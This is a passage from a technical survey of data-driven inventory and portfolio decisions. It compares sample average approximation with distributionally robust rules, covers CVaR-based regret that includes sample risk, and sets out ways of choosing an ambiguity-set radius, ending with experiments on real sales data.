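A set that allows for each project's own error does much better. If the foundation ranks projects by the lower end of a 95% confidence range, subtracting 0.82 from the well-measured estimates and 3.29 from the others, the true value per project is 1.27, almost the same as with shrinking. This works because the two groups have the same average value. If the poorly measured projects were better on average, the foundation could learn this from 5,000 of them and shrink each estimate towards its own group's average, but the robust rule would still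 subtract 3.29 from each of their estimates.

Gupta and Rusmevichientong list data-driven robust optimisation among the methods that may perform poorly with many unknowns and few samples of each. Hong and Lam (2015), in *A Statistical Perspective on Linear Programs with Uncertain Parameters*, make a similar point about linear programs with unknown objective coefficients, where the robust decision can have large regret with significant probability. The radius is also hard to choose with so few samples. Huang, Parolya and van Essen (2024), in *Linear Quasi-Shrinkage Estimator for High-Dimensional Optimization with Linear Constraints*, avoid choosing one by shrinking a large matrix of uncertain constraint coefficients towards a target matrix, using weights estimated from as few as two observations. In their simulations, this gave more stable results than the plain average or a robust method.

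Distributionally robust optimisation with a type-1 Wasserstein ball gives the same newsvendor orders as sample average approximation, so it can't provide the gains from pooling. The two methods tied for last place in the experiments of *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026), which used data from several sources to set orders for a different product.

Ambiguity sets can still be useful for combining data of different quality. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a coffee shop with a few weeks of reliable sales data for one type of coffee and long but corrupted records for others, in which between 10% and 40% of the entries were four times too large. The shop guarded against the distributions that were close to the reliable data and reasonably close to each corrupted record. Each of five coffee types was tested as the one with little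 data, and this method had the lowest cost on new data all five times. Simply merging all the records lost money every time.

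## What if variability in the learned decision also matters?

Expected regret averages over all the data sets a shop could have drawn. This average can understate the risk for a shop that cares mostly about its worst outcomes, because an unlucky data set can combine with unlucky demand. Besbes and Rieger measure both kinds of bad luck together. Under their criterion, SAA's regret in the newsvendor problem can stay above a fixed level however much data the shop has, and no rule's worst-case regret can shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

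### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share s of losses. If s is 10%, it is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, and if s is 100%, it is the expected loss.

Suppose the shop with ten recorded demands earns b = 3 on each unit sold, loses h = 1 on each unit left over, and wants to maximise its average profit over the worst half of outcomes. If it orders 99, the five lowest demands give profits of 149, 185, 201, 221 and 237, which average 198.6. If it orders 80, the worst five profits average 214.4, and no other order does better. In general, when the shop cares about the worst fraction s of outcomes, the best order is the s · b/(b + h) quantile of demand. This is the 0.375 quantile in the example, compared with the 0.75 quantile for a shop that maximises its average profit over all outcomes.

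As in the earlier example of the cheap newspapers, the answer changes if the shop looks at costs instead of profits. The order with the lowest average cost in the worst half of cases is 101, a weighted average of the fourth and ninth smallest demands. *Downside Risk-Averse News-Vendor Minimizing CVaR* gives formulas for both versions when the shop knows the demand distribution. Besbes and Rieger use profits and count a loss as a negative profit.

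A shop that learns from data can apply CVaR at two times. After it has chosen an order, only future demand is uncertain. Before it sees any data, the sample and the resulting order are uncertain too. To estimate the risk at this earlier point, one could apply the same rule to many independent data sets, record one loss for each, and average the worst share of these losses. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) calls the CVaR at this earlier point the combined-risk CVaR. It builds on *Technical note* (Lu, Shanthikumar and Shen, 2015), which studied a repeated newsvendor problem in which the shop doesn't know the parameter of the demand distribution.

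The timing makes no difference to expected cost, because the average of the averages is the overall average, but it does matter for CVaR. A shop that bases its order on data from an unusually slow year can order too little and run out in a week of normal demand.

### Splitting the regret in two

The oracle always makes the same decision, so its only risk comes from the future. Besbes and Rieger split a rule's regret into two parts:

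regret = (average CVaR of the chosen decisions − CVaR of the oracle's decision) + (combined-risk CVaR − average CVaR of the chosen decisions).

The first part is the expected post-sample regret, which measures how much worse the chosen decisions are than the oracle's when only future demand is uncertain. The second part is the sample-risk premium, the extra risk that arises because the decision depends on the sample.

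Neither part can be negative. For the first, this is because no decision has a lower CVaR than the oracle's. For the second, it follows from another formula for the CVaR of a loss L:

min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / s }.

The best t is the cutoff where the worst share of losses begins. When the shop evaluates each decision separately, each has its own cutoff. The combined-risk CVaR uses one cutoff for all of them, so it can't be lower than the average of the separate CVaRs. The premium is zero if a single cutoff is best for every decision the rule makes, as when the rule always makes the same decision.

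Besbes and Rieger give an example with two equally good decisions. One always costs 1, and the other costs 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If s is 50%, both have a CVaR of 1. Suppose a rule picks the first decision in a quarter of data sets and the second in the rest. Over all data sets, the cost is 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half of these outcomes averages 1.25, so the regret is 0.25 even though the rule never makes a bad decision.

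### When the premium dominates

If there is one best decision, the SAA decision typically differs from it by an amount of order 1/√n. As with expected cost, the post-sample regret is then of the order of that difference squared, or 1/n.

The newsvendor's premium shrinks more slowly. Whenever demand is at least as high as the order x, the shop sells out and earns b · x. This happens often enough that the cutoff equals b · x, so the cutoff moves by b · e when the order moves by e. Using a single cutoff for all orders therefore makes the premium proportional to the size of e, and so of order 1/√n. With enough data, the premium makes up almost all of the regret.

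The table shows this for a newsvendor who buys at 0.5, sells at 1, faces uniform demand between 0 and 1, and maximises average profit over the worst 10% of outcomes. The oracle orders 0.05 and earns 0.0125 on average in those outcomes.

| Samples | Expected post-sample regret of SAA | Sample-risk premium of SAA | Premium's share of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.00232 | 0.00745 | 76% |
| 430 | 0.00057 | 0.00464 | 89% |
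| 1,630 | 0.00015 | 0.00258 | 95% |
| 6,430 | 0.00004 | 0.00134 | 97% |

With 110 samples, SAA's total regret is 78% of what the oracle earns in its worst tenth of cases. Measuring only the post-sample regret would give 19%.

If losses are spread smoothly around the cutoff, both parts shrink like 1/n, but the premium can still be much larger. Besbes and Rieger simulated SAA with a squared loss and the worst 5% of outcomes. For exponential outcomes, the premium's share of the total rose from 74% with 100 samples to 85% with 1,600. For log-normal outcomes, it was about 93% throughout. In theory, the log-normal premium will eventually be 418 times the post-sample regret, but with 1,600 samples it was only 14 times as large. The limiting ratio can therefore be far from the ratio at ordinary sample sizes.

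These shares differ between problems. For a gamma distribution with a moderate tail and the worst 20% of outcomes, the limiting ratio is 0.23, so post-sample regret is about four fifths of the total. Post-sample regret also dominates if a rule settles on the wrong decision, as happens when a shop fits the wrong model. The shop's order then hardly varies between samples, so the premium disappears but the error remains.

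### An order that never settles

SAA does worst when several orders are equally good. Suppose demand is 0 with probability 0.375 and 100 otherwise, and the shop again looks at the worst half of its outcomes. An order of 0 never earns or loses anything. An order of 100 loses 100 with probability 0.375 and earns 300 with probability 0.625. Its worst half consists of all the losses and a probability of 0.125 of the gains, and

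(0.375 · 100 − 0.125 · 300) / 0.5 = 0.

Both orders have a CVaR of 0, and so does every order in between. The oracle can choose any of them.

SAA orders 0 if at least 37.5% of the recorded demands are 0, and 100 otherwise. The true probability is exactly 37.5%, so SAA chooses each order with probability about one half, however many samples it uses. Over all data sets, the shop loses 100 with probability 0.1875, earns nothing with probability 0.5 and earns 300 with probability 0.3125. The worst half of outcomes now contains all the losses and no gains, so its average loss is 18.75/0.5 = 37.5. The post-sample regret is zero for every data set, and the premium approaches 37.5 as n grows.

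The worst half no longer includes the gains that balanced the losses from ordering 100, because the cases where the shop ordered nothing replace them. A shop that always ordered 50 would have no regret. Under expected cost, switching between equally good orders does no harm.

Besbes and Rieger prove that such a distribution exists for every s below 100%. If the adversary can also adjust the distribution to the sample size, SAA's worst-case regret approaches

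M · h · b(1 − s) / (h + b(1 − s)),

where M is the highest possible demand. For the shop with M = 100, this is 60. The adversary makes a demand of 0 slightly less likely, by about 0.41/√n, so that SAA orders 100 in 80% of data sets. The outcomes with a gain then have a total probability of one half, so the worst half contains none of them.

### Averaging neighbouring ranks

The shop can make its order less sensitive to the sample by ordering the average of all samples whose rank is within f of SAA's rank, instead of a single ranked sample. The risk-neutral minimax policy of Besbes and Mouchtaki uses at most two neighbouring ranks.

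The width f involves a trade-off. With two-point demand, the number of zeros in the data varies by about √n from one sample to the next. Each additional zero changes the average by about 1/f of the gap between the two demands, so the order varies by about √n/f of the gap. A wide window therefore lowers the premium. But it also gives an order somewhere in the middle when one end is clearly better. This happens if the probability of zero demand is within about f/n of the critical value, and it costs up to about f/n. The two costs are equal when

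√n / f = f / n, which gives f = n^(3/4).

Both are then of order n^(−1/4).

With 10,000 samples, f is 1,000, and the shop averages the samples ranked 2,750 to 4,750. In the two-point example, the order is about 50, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 units. The regret is about 2.5, compared with 37.5 for SAA. If demand is 0 with probability 0.30 instead, the best order is 100, and SAA almost always finds it. The window rule orders about 87, which gives a post-sample regret of 7.5. The variation in its order, with a standard deviation of 2.3 units, adds a premium of about 3.3, so the total regret is about 10.8. For comparison, the oracle earns 60 on average in its worst half of cases.

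Besbes and Rieger prove that no rule has a faster worst-case rate, even if it randomises or knows the highest possible demand. Suppose the highest demand is 1 and a rule's worst-case regret is η. As the probability of zero demand passes the critical value, the rule's average order must fall from near 1 to near 0 within a range of width about η, or the post-sample regret would be too high. At each probability, the order must also stay within about η of a fixed value, or the premium would be too high. Samples from two distributions whose probabilities differ by 1/√n look much alike, so the typical order can change by only about η between them. The range contains about η√n such steps, so the order can change by at most about η²√n in total. This total must be of order 1, so η must be at least of order n^(−1/4).

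A shop therefore needs about 16 times as much data to halve its worst-case regret, compared with four times as much under expected cost. For uniform, exponential, log-normal and gamma demand, however, SAA's combined-risk regret shrinks like 1/√n.

### How the rules compare with finite data

The window rule has the best rate, but other weights on the ranked samples can be better for a given sample size. Besbes and Rieger compute the weights that minimise worst-case regret among all weighted averages of the samples. An adversary again needs only two demand values, 0 and the maximum. The unit-by-unit argument for expected cost doesn't work for CVaR, because whether an outcome counts as one of the worst depends on the other outcomes. Besbes and Rieger instead show that an adversary can keep moving intermediate demand values onto a neighbouring value, without lowering the regret, until only two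 are left.

The table gives worst-case regret for b = 9, h = 1, a highest demand of 1 and the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Rule | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | 5.80 | 1.74 |
| Always order the highest possible demand | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computed weights | 0.84 | 0.41 |

SAA does worse than a rule that ignores the data, even with 10,000 samples. Suppose demand is 0 with probability 2%. Ordering 1 loses 1 in those cases and earns 9 in the others, so it earns 5 on average in its worst 5% of cases. SAA orders the fifth smallest of 100 samples, so it orders nothing if at least five are 0, which happens in 5.1% of data sets. These cases and those in which it orders 1 and sells nothing make up more than 5% of the total, so SAA loses 0.38 on average in its worst 5%. Its regret is therefore 5.38, although its expected post-sample regret is only 0.25.

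The computed weights perform much less well on ordinary demand. With uniform and exponential demand, their combined-risk regret was higher than SAA's at nearly all the sample sizes tested. The weights reduce the premium by accepting orders that are worse on average. Besbes and Rieger therefore add a second step, which minimises the worst-case post-sample regret while letting the worst-case regret rise by 0.01. The resulting rule beat SAA at many, but not all, sample sizes on the four ordinary distributions. The worst-case guarantee also assumes that demand has an upper limit, and only the uniform distribution has one among the four.

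### Who should use this criterion

Combined-risk CVaR suits someone who chooses a rule before seeing the data and will apply it many times, when each large loss is harmful on its own. Besbes and Rieger mention a retailer that sets orders for thousands of products, a cloud provider that plans capacity from recent usage, and an insurer that uses past claims to decide how much risk to keep. Each use of the rule has its own data and its own loss.

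Variability matters less when losses add up. A retailer that has a thousand independent stores and cares only about total profit will earn close to the expected amount, so expected regret is the better measure. Store managers may care more about variability, because other stores don't offset a bad season in their own. *Multilocation Newsvendor Problem* models a chain of this kind, in which the retailer and the managers all use CVaR but the managers are more risk averse.

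The criterion also doesn't suit a shop that already has its ten recorded demands and has to place one order. Its sample is fixed, so it has no reason to guard against other samples it might have drawn. If the shop dislikes risk, it can apply CVaR to future demand alone, and the post-sample regret measures how well it does.

Someone who expects others to judge the decision in hindsight may prefer to limit the largest regrets instead of the largest losses. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, compare a route that always takes 30 minutes with one that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 5 minutes otherwise. The first is faster in the worst 10% of cases, at 30 minutes against 40. But when the second takes 5 minutes, a driver on the first arrives 25 minutes later than necessary, while a driver on the second never arrives more than 10 minutes later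 than necessary. Minimising the worst 10% of regrets therefore favours the second route.

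## How is the radius chosen, and how do the rules compare in experiments?

A decision maker can choose the radius of an ambiguity set to make the predicted cost reliable or to keep regret low, and reliability usually requires a much larger radius. In experiments, robust rules have improved most on SAA when data were scarce or when the rule also used correct information from outside the sample. On real sales data with hundreds of past days, standard robust rules have improved on SAA by less than 1%, even with the best possible radius.

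### Four ways to set a radius

A coverage theorem, like Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's for Wasserstein balls, gives a formula for a reliable radius without any computing, but a shop can't evaluate it exactly because its constants depend on the unknown distribution. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang, 2025) uses such a theorem to prove that its predicted profit is reliable. But its experiments use a radius of 0.1/√n without explaining the 0.1, so the theorem may not apply to the radius tested.

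Cross-validation aims for a low expected cost:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the problem on four parts and measure the cost of the decision on the fifth. Repeat this until each part has been the test part once.
3. Pick the radius with the lowest average cost and solve the problem again with all the data.

With 20 candidate radii, the decision maker has to solve 100 problems before the final one. Jin and colleagues timed this for a portfolio problem with 500 samples. Choosing a Wasserstein radius took 402 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds to solve the problem once. When they also imposed conditions on the mean and covariance, choosing the radius took more than four and a half hours.

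The main weakness of cross-validation is noise. For the shop with normal demand (mean 90, standard deviation 21, b = 3 and h = 1), the best order is 104.2, and an order of 102.2 costs 0.12 more on average. Over 52 weeks of demand, the average cost difference between these orders has a standard deviation of 0.48, so the worse order looks better about 40% of the time. Many radii lead to orders that are even closer together, and cross-validation can hardly distinguish them.

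Bootstrap resampling can serve either aim, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use it for reliability. They draw new data sets of the same size from the recorded data, with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the observations each time. They solve the problem on each new data set and estimate the true cost from the observations left out. They then choose the smallest radius at which the predicted cost is at least as high as this estimate in, say, 90% of the new data sets. This takes even more computing than cross-validation. It also can't allow for events absent from the original data, because no resampled data set will contain them.

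Gotoh and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate which value of their robustness parameter gives the lowest expected cost in their inventory example. They simulated 500 data sets and drew 50 bootstrap samples from each. With 15 observations, the best value was −0.0016, which is slightly optimistic. The bootstrap estimates averaged 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.028, so the typical error was many times the size of the best value.

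The Wasserstein profile method is Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's smallest-ball approach from an earlier section. For the shop, the ball only has to contain a distribution under which the order of 104.2 is optimal, which is any distribution that puts probability 0.75 at or below 104.2. If only 70% of the recorded demands are that low, moving 5% of the probability down to 104.2 from just above it produces such a distribution. That probability lies within about 3.3 units of 104.2 and moves 1.65 units on average, so the type-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.05 · 1.65, or about 0.08. With 52 weeks of data, the distance from the recorded demands to the nearest such distribution is below about 0.5 in 95% of data sets.

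A ball that covers the true distribution must be several times larger. The profile method also takes little computation, but the shop knows neither 104.2 nor the density of demand near it, so it must rely on estimates and large-sample approximations.

The profile radius doesn't make the predicted cost reliable. A type-1 ball of radius 0.5 adds 1.5 to the shop's predicted cost, but the prediction is still too low in more than 40% of data sets, compared with less than 5% for a radius of 2.

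### Reliability and regret require different radii

With a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius r, the shop orders 0.577r more than under SAA, and its predicted cost rises by 1.73r.

If the shop has 1,000 recorded demands, the average cost over the sample differs from the true expected cost by about 0.68, so the shop needs a margin of about 1.16 for its prediction to be at least the true expected cost 95% of the time. That requires a radius of 0.67, which raises the order by 0.39 units and the expected regret by about 14%. Expected regret is lowest at a radius of less than 0.1.

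More data doesn't remove this conflict. The sampling noise in the predicted cost shrinks like 1/√n, so a radius chosen for reliability has to shrink at the same rate, which by Lam's theorem is too slow for low regret. For the shop, the increase in regret approaches 17% of SAA's regret as n grows.

A shop can avoid the conflict by using SAA for the order and a separate margin for the budget. Choosing the radius with the lowest cost by cross-validation is not designed to make the resulting prediction reliable, so researchers who do this should not expect it to be.

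### Plotting cost against variability

A decision maker can compute the decision for a range of radii and plot the average cost of each decision against how much that cost varies, rather than look for a single best radius. Gotoh and colleagues recommend judging robust rules by this trade-off, because a small radius lowers the variance much more than it raises the average cost, compared with SAA.

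The table shows the trade-off for the shop with normal demand. Each order minimises the expected cost plus a weight times the standard deviation of the cost, which approximates a robust rule with a small KL or chi-squared ball.

| Weight on the standard deviation | Order | Expected cost | Standard deviation of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.2 | 26.7 | 21.4 |
| 0.45 | 107 | 26.9 | 20.1 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 27.7 | 19.3 |
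| 21 | 115 | 29.8 | 18.7 |

Raising the order from 104.2 to 107 increases the expected cost by 0.9% and lowers the standard deviation by 6%. Raising it from 110 to 115 increases the expected cost by 8% and lowers the standard deviation by only 3%. A manager who sees this table will probably choose an order between 104 and 110, without having to think about the radius.

In practice the shop has to estimate the curve, for example by applying each rule to bootstrap samples. This is easier than finding the radius with the lowest expected cost. Gotoh and colleagues point out that, in that search, getting the sign of the robustness parameter wrong can make the decision less robust than SAA's.

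The type of ambiguity set also affects which risks a robust rule reduces. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, use the fact that for a small radius, Wasserstein DRO is approximately SAA plus the radius times a measure of how sensitive the cost is to changes in the data. The type-1 distance uses the largest sensitivity over all samples, type-2 the root mean square, and type-∞ the average. For the shop, the sensitivity is 3 for the quarter of demands above the order and 1 for the rest, so the three measures are 3, 1.73 and 1.5.

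They constructed a problem with two equally good decisions to show the consequences. Over a range of radii, the type-1 and type-2 rules had similar expected costs, but the average of the worst 5% of costs was further above the mean for the type-2 rule. The example is artificial and doesn't show that type-1 balls protect better against extreme costs in general.

### A portfolio of ten assets

The portfolio experiment by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn is a standard test for Wasserstein DRO. They simulated normally distributed returns for ten assets, with 30, 300 or 3,000 training samples, and repeated each experiment 200 times. Assets with higher average returns are riskier. An investor divides a budget among the assets to minimise the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses.

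As the radius grew from zero, the true cost of the chosen portfolio first fell and then rose. The reason is that SAA puts too much money into assets that happened to do well in the sample. In this problem, a change in the return of the whole portfolio can change the objective by up to 1 + 10/0.2 = 51 times as much. If the distance between two sets of returns is the sum of the absolute changes, the Wasserstein ball adds

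51 · r · (largest share invested in any one asset)

to the sample cost. This penalty is 51r if all the money is in one asset and 5.1r if the investor splits it equally. A larger radius therefore leads to a more even portfolio, and in the limit to an equal split.

An investor doesn't know how the true cost varies with the radius, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also chose the radius by cross-validation and by holding out part of the data. This makes the comparison with SAA fair, since neither method used the test distribution, and 200 repetitions are enough to average out most of the sampling variation. However, the returns were simulated, and the training and test returns came from the same distribution. Splitting the money equally requires no data, so it is as important a benchmark as SAA.

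### Mixing SAA with a moment set

Jin and colleagues combine SAA and moment-based DRO so that the decision maker doesn't have to judge whether there is enough data for SAA. They choose x to minimise

(1 − λ) · (average cost on the data) + λ · (worst-case expected cost over the moment set),

with λ = C/√n for some constant C. For the shop with ten recorded demands and Scarf's moment set, the order stays at SAA's 99 until λ reaches 0.48. With λ = 0.8 it is about 101, and with λ = 1 it is Scarf's 102.1.

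They prove that the mixture's predicted cost converges to the oracle's cost as n grows. They suggest choosing C by cross-validation, by minimising the width of a confidence interval for the cost, or by taking the square root of the smallest sample size the decision maker expects to have. If that size is 25, C is 5, and λ is 1 with 25 samples, 0.5 with 100 and 0.22 with 500. The decision maker can use the same C for any sample size.

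Jin and colleagues also state that for a suitable λ, the mixture's ambiguity set contains the true distribution with high probability. This can't be right for continuous distributions if λ is below 1, because every distribution in the set puts positive probability on each recorded value, as in a KL ball around the data. By Lam's theorem, a weight of order 1/√n also can't lower the leading regret in smooth problems.

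Any advantage of the mixture must therefore come from small samples. Jin and colleagues tested the mixture on the portfolio problem with the settings of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, using between 25 and 500 samples, 200 repetitions and a million test samples. The mixture performed better on the test data than Wasserstein DRO with a cross-validated radius at every sample size, whichever way they chose C, and the difference was largest for small samples.

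A third rule, which restricted the Wasserstein ball to distributions with suitable moments, did about as well as the mixture with up to 50 samples but fell behind with more. With 500 samples, cross-validation chose a radius of 0.09 for this rule, compared with 0.01 for the plain Wasserstein ball. A radius of 0.01 was impossible under the third rule because no distribution that close to the data satisfied the moment conditions.

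The experiment has two weaknesses. The mixture used the true mean and average deviation of each asset's return, whereas the plain Wasserstein rule used only the samples. A real investor doesn't know the true mean returns, which are hard to estimate. The portfolio test also did not include SAA.

A related test suggests that the true moments were important. Tsang and Shehadeh had independently proposed a similar mixture, and Jin and colleagues tested two versions of it on the same problem, one with a moment set estimated from the samples and the other with a divergence ball. Both did worse than Wasserstein DRO at every sample size. These mixtures also chose their weights differently, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the true moments.

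The mixture may be more useful for shrinking a large problem. Jin and colleagues considered a network of shops that can send stock to each other after they see demand. Solving the SAA problem with 1,000 demand scenarios took 21 hours. With 100 scenarios, they picked ten at random and added a moment set based on all 100. The cost of their decision differed from that of the full SAA decision by about 1%, compared with 224% for SAA on ten random scenarios. They averaged over only five runs, but the gap is very large. Needing the true moments was not a problem here, because the mean of 100 known scenarios is easy to compute.

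### Ordering cloth before demand is known

Papavassilopoulos and colleagues study a clothing firm that buys raw material and makes some of its products before it knows demand. Afterwards it can use the remaining material to make more, at a higher cost per unit. They compare three rules on simulated log-normal demand:

- SAA.
- A moment rule that guards against every distribution with the same mean and mean absolute deviation as the sample.
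- DRO with a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1/√n.

With few samples, the moment rule earned the highest profit on new data. A mean and an average deviation are easier to estimate from a few observations than a whole distribution. As the sample grew, SAA and Wasserstein DRO overtook the moment rule, which doesn't converge to the best decision. The moment rule still produced less waste, because it bought less material.

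The Wasserstein rule earned more than SAA at every sample size tested, and Papavassilopoulos and colleagues conclude that it is strictly better. The evidence is thin, because they used only one demand distribution, one set of costs and 50 simulated data sets per sample size. If the expected profit is smooth near the best decision, Lam's theorem implies that a radius of order 1/√n does slightly worse than SAA once n is large enough. The 0.1 also depends on the unit of measurement, so a firm that counts shirts instead of fractions of the market would need a different number.

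They left SAA out of their main experiments for this reason. Instead, they compared each robust rule, given ten observations, with a rule that assumes demand is uniform. When demand followed a skewed beta distribution with a much lower mean, both robust rules earned about 141% more than the uniform rule. This shows how much assuming the wrong distribution and ignoring the data can reduce earnings. SAA doesn't make that assumption either, so the result is little evidence for the value of robustness.

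### Robust rules on real sales data

Lam and Wang compared rules on sales records from a restaurant, a bakery chain and a larger retail data set called SID, which covers 50 products in ten shops. Each product had between 765 and 1,826 days of data. A unit cost 1 and sold for 5, so the critical quantile was 0.8. The plain rule applies SAA to the demands on past days with similar features, such as weather, holidays and recent sales. It finds those days using nearest neighbours, a decision tree or a random forest (the average of many trees).

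Their own rule corrects this order using a forecast of mean demand. They trained the forecasting model on more data than the plain rule uses, including sales of other products or in other shops. If demand on the similar days averaged 5 units above the forecast, those days were probably unusually busy, and the order based on them is too high. The rule lowers the order by an amount estimated from the data, which would be about 5 units if the variation around the forecast were normally distributed.

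The table gives the increase in profit over the plain rule.

| Data | Way of finding similar days | Lam and Wang's correction | Chi-squared rule | Penalty on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Nearest neighbours | 2.4% | 0.28% | 0.16% |
| Restaurant | Decision tree | 4.5% | 0.85% | 0.37% |
| Restaurant | Random forest | 0.5% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| Bakery | Nearest neighbours | 7.7% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
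| Bakery | Decision tree | 4.5% | 0.40% | 0.07% |
| Bakery | Random forest | 1.6% | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| SID | Nearest neighbours | 0.8% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| SID | Decision tree | 0.8% | 0.18% | 0.03% |
| SID | Random forest | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The correction's gain was statistically significant in eight of the nine cases; the exception was the restaurant with a random forest. In the bakery, correcting the nearest-neighbour rule raised its profit to match that of the uncorrected random forest. A simpler version always lowers the order by the full average surprise. It did better than the estimated correction in five cases but lost money in the bakery with a random forest.

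The chi-squared rule and the penalty never gained as much as 1%, even though Lam and Wang chose the size for each problem, positive or negative, that did best on the true distribution. For real sales, that presumably means the data used for evaluation. A shop could not choose the size this way, and because a size of zero gives the plain rule, doing so almost guarantees some gain, even if only by luck. Many experiments that favour DRO could have the same flaw, but here it makes the negative result more convincing.

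The comparison is less fair to the plain rule, because the correction uses a forecast that contains additional information. For the restaurant, Lam and Wang checked this by giving the plain rule same-day demand for other products as an extra feature. This raised profit by 1.8% with the random forest, more than the correction did, but made little difference for the other two methods. A shop with good data on related products should therefore try adding it to the model before anything more elaborate.

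They repeated the experiment with 40 random seeds for the restaurant, 10 for the bakery and 5 for SID, and called a gain significant only if it passed the test for every seed. But the test treats each product in each shop as independent evidence. Shops in the same chain share holidays and often weather, so the test underestimates the uncertainty.

Lam and Wang also cite a 2023 comparison on tabular data by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, in which DRO methods gained little over SAA. The real data sets here had hundreds of days per product, so neither result rules out larger gains with only a handful of samples, where robust rules did better in the simulations.
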